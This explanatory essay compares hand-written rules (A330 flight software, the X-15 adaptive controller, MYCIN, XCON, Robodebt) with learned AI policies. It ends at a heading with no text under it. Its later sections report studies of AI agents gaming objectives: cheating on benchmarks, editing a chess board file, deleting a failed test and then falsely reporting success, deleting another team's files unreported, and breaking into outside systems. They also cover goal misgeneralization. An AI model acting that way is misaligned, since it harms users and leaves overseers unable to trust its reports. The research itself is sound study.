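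Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them exposed the gap. Nobody had fully considered that one unit might produce frequent spikes, and the unit's manufacturer hadn't foreseen that failure either. Investigators knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation.

The flaw changed an aircraft's flight path once in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That rate was within the certification limit for an effect of this severity, so by that standard the rule was safe enough, even though its designers had missed a case. Airbus still redesigned the algorithm so that false data from one unit could no longer affect it.

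### The X-15: a controller that set its own gains

The designers of the X-15 tried a different approach to conditions they could not fully predict, giving one of the three planes a controller that adjusted its own gains in flight. The X-15 was an experimental American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to 354,200 feet and more than six times the speed of sound. Control surfaces that work powerfully in dense air do almost nothing at that height. The X-15-3 had the self-adjusting controller, called the MH-96, and the other two planes used standard controllers with gains that the pilot could select.

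The MH-96 raised each gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, then backed off. In the reconstruction by Dydek and colleagues, the test is:

y = |F| − k

F is the part of the controller's output at the frequency where instability would show up, and k is the largest oscillation the engineers would accept. The controller lowers the gain when y is positive and raises it when y is negative. People wrote both the control law and the rule for adjusting it, and only the gain values came from what happened in flight, so this isn't a learned policy like Zhu and colleagues' car-following network.

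NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews 65 flights with the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain in flight. The aircraft responded in nearly the same way across very different conditions, and the engineers hadn't needed accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics to achieve this. The improvement was greatest during re-entry, when conditions changed most. But pilots' commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at a bad moment, and the gain sometimes rose past the stable limit. Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed, because backup channels and the changing gain compensated. NASA counted that as reliability, though it also meant a pilot might not know the system had lost some of its margin.

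On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. Starting a minute after launch, electrical arcing from the experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later its MH-96 flight-control system began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

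The oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, so the adaptive controller was directly involved. But Barshi and colleagues also blame managers who had not required proper testing of the experiment, and ground controllers who did not abort the flight despite clear signs of trouble. They conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. By then he had an extremely high workload, as the 737 MAX crews did.

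Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by removing 80% of the effectiveness of one control surface. With their model of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft lost control much as the real one had. With a modern adaptive controller, designed with a mathematical guarantee of stability, it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. This result suggests that adaptive control in general was not to blame. It can't support their broader claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, because the simulation tested only one assumed fault and didn't reproduce every stage of the accident.

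The flight statistics are also inconclusive. The X-15 program made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96, and had one fatal accident, which happened on an MH-96 flight of the X-15-3. If every flight had been equally dangerous, the chance of the accident happening on one of those 65 flights would still have been about one in three. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. How reassuring that is depends on how many such vehicles crews have flown.

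Researchers kept working on adaptive control after the accident. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) reports that "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between performance and stability led them towards controllers they could prove stable. The paper doesn't attribute this change to the crash alone. Engineers have since put adaptive controllers on several unmanned aircraft, as *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts.

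### Accidents per million flights

Western-built passenger and cargo jets made about 35.2 million flights in 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides these jets into four generations and averages their fatal accident rates over ten years, because a single year has too few accidents to show a trend.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
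|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

Envelope protection is a set of hand-written limits that stop a pilot's command from taking the aircraft into a dangerous state, such as a stall. Airbus classes the 737 MAX as a third-generation jet. If third-generation jets made about 14 million flights a year over the decade, as they did in 2025, a rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights implies about 20 fatal accidents. The two MCAS crashes would be about a tenth of that total. Both came within two years of the MAX's first passenger flight, so an average for the whole generation can hide a dangerous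 model.

These figures come from Airbus, which built the jets that made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. They leave out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in India in June 2025, because investigators hadn't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth-generation rate by only 0.01 accidents per million flights, even if those jets had made as few as 100 million flights in the decade.

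Other counts are higher because they cover more kinds of aircraft and accident. *IATA Safety Report 2025* (newmobility.news, 2026) cites figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, which is still only about one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights.

### How much credit do the written rules deserve?

The best evidence for explicit rules comes from loss of control in flight, the kind of accident that envelope protection should prevent. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower for fourth-generation jets than for third-generation jets, and that fourth-generation jets had none in the last decade. Airbus credits envelope protection. But the 91% compares averages over each generation's whole service life, and third-generation jets did more of their flying in the 1980s and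 1990s, when flying was more dangerous for many reasons.

Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, give a rough idea of how much those other reasons matter. Envelope protection does little to prevent them, yet their fatal rate is also 60% lower in the fourth generation. If general improvements had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60%, 40 of every 100 would have remained. The actual figure is 9, so envelope protection might account for the fall from 40 to 9. This estimate is crude, partly because some newer jets have systems designed to prevent runway excursions, but it suggests that the written limits have a large benefit, though a smaller one than the 91% figure implies.

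Airbus attributes much of the long-term improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. Other equipment also helped, including terrain warnings and TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Certification limits how often a failure may happen according to its severity, and manufacturers meet these limits partly through redundancy, such as the A330's three sensor units. MCAS had a second sensor available, but none of its rules used it as a check.

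Pilots also keep many faults out of the accident figures. The Lion Air crew who disconnected the stabiliser's motor faced the same fault that killed the crew on the aircraft's next flight, but only the later flight counts as an accident. The published rates therefore measure the software and the pilots together, and are weak evidence of how often the software alone fails. They also don't show that learned policies would do worse, because no airline fleet flies under a learned control law.

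Investigation lowers the accident rate over time because engineers can correct a design fault in every aircraft of a type, as Airbus set out to do with its A320 software action in 2025. How much this helps depends on how quickly the fault is found and corrected. The second MAX crash came 132 days after the first, while Boeing was still working on new MCAS software. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that IATA is worried about accident investigations that finish late.

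Readable rules helped mainly after the Qantas 72 accident. Reviewers had missed the flaw in the A330's algorithm when they checked it in the early 1990s. Once investigators had the flight data, they could trace the fault to one 1.2-second rule, and Airbus could rewrite it.

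## Where do expert systems and automated official rules break down?

Expert systems are harder to check by reading than the A330's 1.2-second rule because they use hundreds or thousands of rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. The rules in automated benefit systems can be simple enough to check with a calculator, but a single mistake affects everyone whose payments the agency reviews.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

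Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an early version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Medical specialists supplied the content of the rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which ones to apply to each patient.

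The engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected every rule that could identify one and checked whether each rule's conditions were met. Some conditions were the conclusions of other rules, so the engine worked back through those rules too, until it reached facts it could prompt the doctor to enter.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN stored a certainty factor with each fact and each rule. This was a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), with 0 for evidence that was absent or evenly balanced. One of Shortliffe's examples is a rule with three conditions:

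- the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test);
- it is rod-shaped;
- it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen.

If all three hold, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the certainty factors for the three conditions are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the three together, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

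0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If the evidence for the third condition had been 0.2 or less, a cut-off the builders chose by trial, the engine would have treated the condition as false and skipped the rule. At 0.21 the rule would still apply, but its conclusion would have a certainty of only 0.17, too low on its own to satisfy a condition in any later rule.

### MYCIN against the specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten meningitis cases. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked difficult cases from hospital records and made sure they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment from the same written summary. The researchers also included the treatment the hospital had actually given.

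Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten treatments for each patient. They didn't know who had prescribed what, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
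| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best specialist. The ratings came from eight people judging the same ten patients, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent opinions would. The study supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task, but ten patients are too few to reveal much about rare errors. Even if MYCIN's treatments missed the organism in a quarter of such cases, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no misses in ten.

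The ratings also depended on how much caution the evaluators wanted. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and most of those who objected would have started with two drugs. By contrast, the hospital's own doctors gave two or three drugs in six of the ten cases when one or none would have been enough, which exposes patients to more side effects.

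MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Money for extending the rules was also hard to find, and two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford.

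There is no record of how often MYCIN would have harmed or helped patients in routine use. The evaluation tested its rules on the kinds of cases they were written for, with carefully prepared inputs. On a ward, tired doctors would have typed in the facts, and some patients would have had conditions the program wasn't designed to treat.

### Cases outside the rules

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually can't detect when a case falls outside it. His example was MYCIN, a medical expert system. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most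 likely die first, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs separate treatment.

MYCIN could fail this way even if all its rules were correct, because they dealt with which antibiotics to give and the patient needed more than antibiotics. McCarthy pointed out that the program had no way to represent illness or death. The selling program in the flash crash had a similar gap, since its rule took no account of price.

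MYCIN handled another kind of unfamiliar case better. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease wasn't on its list, because doctors came to understand the disease only after the program was finished. If a user typed in a name that wasn't on the list, the program displayed "unrecognized response". That is unhelpful but much safer than the cholera advice, because the doctor knows at once to look elsewhere. Hand-written rules give such a warning only where someone included a check, and a check for unknown names doesn't catch a known organism that needs an unusual treatment.

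McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treating. When he asked experts whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others said it wasn't close to usable because it didn't "know its own limitations". McCarthy suspected that the second group underestimated doctors. He may have been right, but Boeing also relied on pilots to make up for a rule's limits, and two of the three crews who faced the false sensor reading did not.

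### Thousands of rules that keep changing

Rules also need upkeep, because rules that were correct when written can become wrong. MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in late 1978, and within five years its advice on antibiotics was badly out of date because new drugs had changed the usual treatment of several common infections.

Keeping an expert system up to date can take constant work. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used the expert system XCON to configure its computers. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company was writing a successor in a new rule language.

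Part of the difficulty is that rules affect one another. An engineer can read one rule in a minute, but changing it can alter when another applies, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. According to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), XCON's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise.

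Wright and colleagues built a system similar to XCON for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as those XCON handled. They wrote the product knowledge as structured descriptions instead of free-standing rules, in a language whose software could detect contradictions. By their own account, this made the system easier to maintain and improved its output. Some of XCON's trouble therefore came from the form of its rules, and better tools can reduce it. But a contradiction check can't detect an outdated rule that is consistent with the others.

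### Rules without their reasons

Someone who has to update a rule needs to know why it is there. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, discovered how little of this the program contained when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, discusses this one:

"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

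The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this information. When the program asked a question, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "WHY" again showed the goal that the rule served, and then the goal behind that one. But the program could not show the medical facts that justified the rule.

A rule given without its reason is hard to apply to unusual cases. A doctor who knows that children aren't given tetracycline because it discolours their teeth can decide to accept the discolouration if no other drug is likely to save a child's life. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would discolour the child's teeth or be fatal.

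Other rules relied on unstated assumptions. Some applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had no medical basis. The rule writer had assumed that children aren't alcoholics, and added the condition so that the program wouldn't ask about drinking when the patient was a child. The rules would therefore not apply to a 16-year-old who drank heavily, and a reader couldn't tell from them whether that was deliberate.

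Even the certainty factors were ambiguous. Clancey found that in rules about causes, they generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A dangerous but unlikely infection could therefore get the same number as a likely but mild one. Anyone revising that number would have to guess which judgement the original expert had in mind. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the work, reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

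Clancey proposed recording the reasons alongside MYCIN's rules, rather than having the system reason through the full biology each time. Experts don't reason that way either, and many can't readily explain rules that they follow successfully. A causal explanation can also go on almost indefinitely, in this case down to the chemistry of how tetracycline binds to bone. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he claimed more modestly that such records help later readers interpret and improve a rule, but don't prove it correct.

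A trained network doesn't record its reasons either, so this finding is no argument for learned policies. It does limit how useful readable rules are, because an engineer can read a rule to learn what the system will do in a given case but needs other knowledge to judge whether the system should do it.

### Robodebt: a false average

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme relied on a much simpler rule than any of MYCIN's. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid, as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the department's evidence was often an annual figure. The scheme divided that figure evenly across the year, a method called "income averaging".

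Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Their annual record would show A$26,000. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person correctly reported earning nothing.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) At an income of A$1,000, the person would be entitled to

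600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

The department paid A$600 in each of 13 fortnights, so it appears to have overpaid by A$450 each time. The person receives a demand for A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes how Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the public inquiry and found that hardly any recipients had earnings that steady. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging also tended to move income into the fortnights when people were on benefit, because people usually claim when their earnings are low,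 so the errors didn't cancel out.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt without causing harm on this scale. The legal magazine LSJ quotes the inquiry's finding that they had done so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that made the answer more reliable. Robodebt was meant to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments. A rough estimate, previously used in a few cases and checked by a person, became the main evidence against hundreds of thousands of people.

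The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. It was also inconsistent with social security law, which required an official to establish that the person was overpaid in a particular fortnight. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, his statement on the day he received the report, Prime Minister Albanese quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

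Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

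Unlike Knight's router, Robodebt's calculation worked as its designers intended, but the design conflicted with the law. It would have helped to test the calculation on a few people whose fortnightly earnings were already known, or to ask a lawyer whether an annual average could establish a debt.

### Why a simple error lasted more than four years

As at Knight, most of Robodebt's harm came after people had noticed the failure. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It continued for nearly three more years, about two-thirds of its life. If the debts had built up at an even rate, stopping at the end of 2016 would have prevented more than A$1.1 billion of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the scheme began as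 a pilot and expanded later.

The simplicity of the rule did help people find the error. Whiteford at first thought "they can't possibly have done that", but warned about averaging in 2017. Anyone with a full set of payslips could show that a particular debt was wrong. But someone who received a notice in 2016 about 2010–11 needed payslips that were five or six years old, and many people don't keep them that long.

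People who did appeal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia refers to many decisions in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected the use of averaging. Those decisions settled the appellants' debts but didn't bind the department in other cases, and it kept using averaging. Several inquiries by oversight agencies didn't stop it either. The commission was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

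Readable rules therefore made the error easy to demonstrate, but they did not make the department correct it, and no outside body forced it to act on the tribunal's findings. The royal commission's July 2023 report proposed, among other things, consulting welfare advocates before starting such programs and giving them an easier way to contact the benefits agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people the royal commission had referred to it, followed in March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended.

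A learned model would not have solved the basic problem. Someone who earns A$26,000 evenly over a year and someone who earns it all in six months have the same annual total, so no method can tell them apart from that total alone. A model with more information, such as a person's occupation, might have estimated who was more likely to have been overpaid. Those estimates could have helped officials choose which files to examine, but they still wouldn't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. If the department had issued debts based on them, those debts would have been open to the same legal objection.

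The readable rule did have an advantage over such a model. Once a tribunal had rejected averaging in one case, a lawyer could see that every debt based only on averaging had the same defect. The government could also end the practice with a single instruction, and in November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on that basis. With a trained network, each false debt might have looked like a separate mistake, and lawyers would have needed many cases, or access to the model, to show that the debts had a common cause.

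## Do learned policies fail in ways that hand-written rules do not?

Robodebt's false debts all came from one readable rule, but a faulty learned policy usually contains no such rule. This makes its faults harder to trace, but not different in kind. Most failures that researchers associate with machine learning have close equivalents in hand-written systems, and only one seems to have none.

### High scores by unwanted means

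Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures it in AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and open files on a computer. One task gives the agent a photograph and asks where it was taken. The prompt describes a contest between players who work from visual clues, but data stored with the image points to a file that holds the true coordinates. The agent has cheated if it tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

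Across ten categories of task, nine agents tried to cheat in roughly 11% to 78% of attempts. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often lowered the rate but didn't reliably prevent cheating. In a protein-design task, after a checker had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the colleague's file with its next command.

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If a grader can't tell an honest answer from a copied one, training strengthens both. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct,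 but no better at answering correctly.

Agents were already gaming objectives in 2025. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. Later work suggests that such rates depend heavily on wording. Cheating fell sharply in another chess test when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the goal was to show ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs.

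A hand-written rule can't search for loopholes, but the people it applies to can. If a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, some customers will add an item to qualify and then return it. The shop's loss can be as real as one caused by a cheating agent, but the customers are outside the system, while the agent is the part that its owner relies on to do the work. Gaming also isn't specific to neural networks, because any optimiser can exploit a flaw in a cost function that people wrote.

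### How often agents cheat

The most recent measurements of cheating differ so much between models that no single figure describes learned systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost eighty times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and filed no report.

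Low rates should be read with some caution. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score on their test means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

The rates appear to be lower in ordinary use than in most of these tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Nothing breaks immediately in such cases, so the user has no reason to look until a fault appears that the missing test would have caught. In the formula for expected harm, n, the time until someone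 notices, could be months.

Other agent accidents are sudden. *CheatBench* describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company's systems. Investigators identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, including 622 of destructive actions. An automated classifier rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without a count of all agent sessions, the same problem as with Knight Capital.

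Hand-written scripts and learned policies can both delete the wrong files, but learned policies can also copy bad behavior from other programs, which scripts do not do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The trading programs in the flash crash also reacted to one another, but they did not adopt one another's rules.

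### The right skills and the wrong goal

A learned policy can also go wrong when the objective is sound. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth ten. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

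The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but training had produced a policy of moving right, which earned as many points as going for the coin as long as the coin stayed at the end.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. For them, a policy has the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

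P(behaviour | an agent pursuing some reward) > P(behaviour | a mechanism pursuing none)

Under this definition, assuming that the policy pursues some goal explains its behaviour better than assuming that it doesn't, but the definition doesn't identify the goal. "Walk to the tall wall" would also fit the CoinRun results, although further tests favoured "go right". The researchers consider wrong goals potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

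An ordinary success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In some levels, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

Training scores can't reveal the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals "may be behaviourally indistinguishable during training" and still lead to different behaviour later. The remedy is to vary the training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This takes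 little effort, but designers have to know which coincidence to remove from the training levels, and in CoinRun they knew because they had created it.

Later research makes it harder to dismiss such behaviour as random error. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, often ones it had never seen. Training had not required consistent choices, but the researchers could give each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores, these correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, so retraining on a new goal did not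 simply erase the old one. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history. This might one day provide a warning, but they have shown it only in small mazes.

Among hand-written systems, MCAS came closest to this kind of failure, because it kept counteracting the pilots. But Boeing had written its aim into the rule, so an engineer could have asked what would happen if the sensor reading was false. The CoinRun agent learned to go right even though neither its reward nor its code specified that aim.

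Hand-written rules can also combine to produce results that nobody intended, as they did in the flash crash. But once the exchange's pause had stopped the fall, nothing in the market worked to restart it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, would probably jump over a new obstacle and carry on to the wrong place. Hand-written rules therefore have no real counterpart to this competent pursuit of an aim nobody wrote down. The clearest evidence of this failure still comes from games and mazes, where researchers can be sure what the intended goal was, so it is hard to say how common it is in systems people use.

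### Unfamiliar situations and small changes

CoinRun is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or designed for and those it meets in use. The agent kept its skill in that case, but often the skill fails too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives examples from language models' answers to altered riddles. The models sometimes gave the textbook answer to the famous version, even though the question had changed the condition that answer depended on. This error and accepting false premises together accounted for 8% of wrong answers.

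Hand-written rules can also fail on cases outside their range, as MYCIN's cholera advice and Robodebt's income averaging showed. But an explicit rule can include a test for those cases, like MYCIN's check for unknown organisms. A network normally produces an answer of the same form for every input, so its designers have to add any warning separately.

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how irregular a learned system's weak spots can be. It contains 136 families of four closely related questions, most of which take a person about a minute. It includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores don't represent everyday use. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the same models passed only 86% of families on average.

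Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If errors fell at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get sixteen answers right with probability

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy but passed 92.4% of families, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost always got the rest right. This pattern is safer than scattered errors because a repeated fault is easier to catch in testing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Companies usually have their models choose words partly at random, so some of this inconsistency comes from that design choice rather than from learning.

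The differences between related questions are harder to explain. When one of the twelve best models failed a family of related questions, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made 11 errors on the other three versions combined.

The A330's flight computers had a similarly narrow weakness, but investigators could trace it to one written rule. Kelly and colleagues classified the models' mistakes and found that 73% were errors of visual perception, but they had no rule they could use to predict the next mistake.

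Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering the original question correctly in about 91% of families, below the best models' single-try scores. But people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst. Someone who checks a model's work by asking what a person would find difficult will therefore check the wrong parts.

### Successful runs that break safety rules

A policy can also reach the right goal in an unsafe way. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, tested seven robot policies, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. The tests took place in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. The researchers wrote safety rules in a formal language for statements about time, such as:

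always (object grasped → (grasp stable until object released))

A program checked every moment of each run against the rules. Depending on the policy, robots broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of runs in the kitchen tasks and 3% to 27% in the simpler tabletop tasks. Failed runs were riskier, but every policy also broke rules in runs that completed the task. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, violations per opportunity were higher in successful runs (about 0.10) than in all runs (about 0.06), which suggests that some robots succeeded through unsafe contact.

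In the tabletop tests, the policies that completed more tasks also broke fewer rules per opportunity, but there was no such link in the kitchen tests. These tests were simulations in which the checking program knew the exact position of every object, so real robots could break rules at different rates.

Huang and colleagues also told one robot policy to be careful. A short safety instruction cut its success rate from 44% to 26%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 72% to 69%. A long instruction that listed each hazard cut success to 7%, and 65% of runs still had a violation. Putting a rule in a learned policy's instructions is evidently very different from writing it into a controller's code.

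The hand-written selling program in the flash crash failed in the same way, because it met its own measure of success while the price collapsed. Any system can fail this way if people judge it only by whether it finishes the job.

### Opponents that search for weak spots

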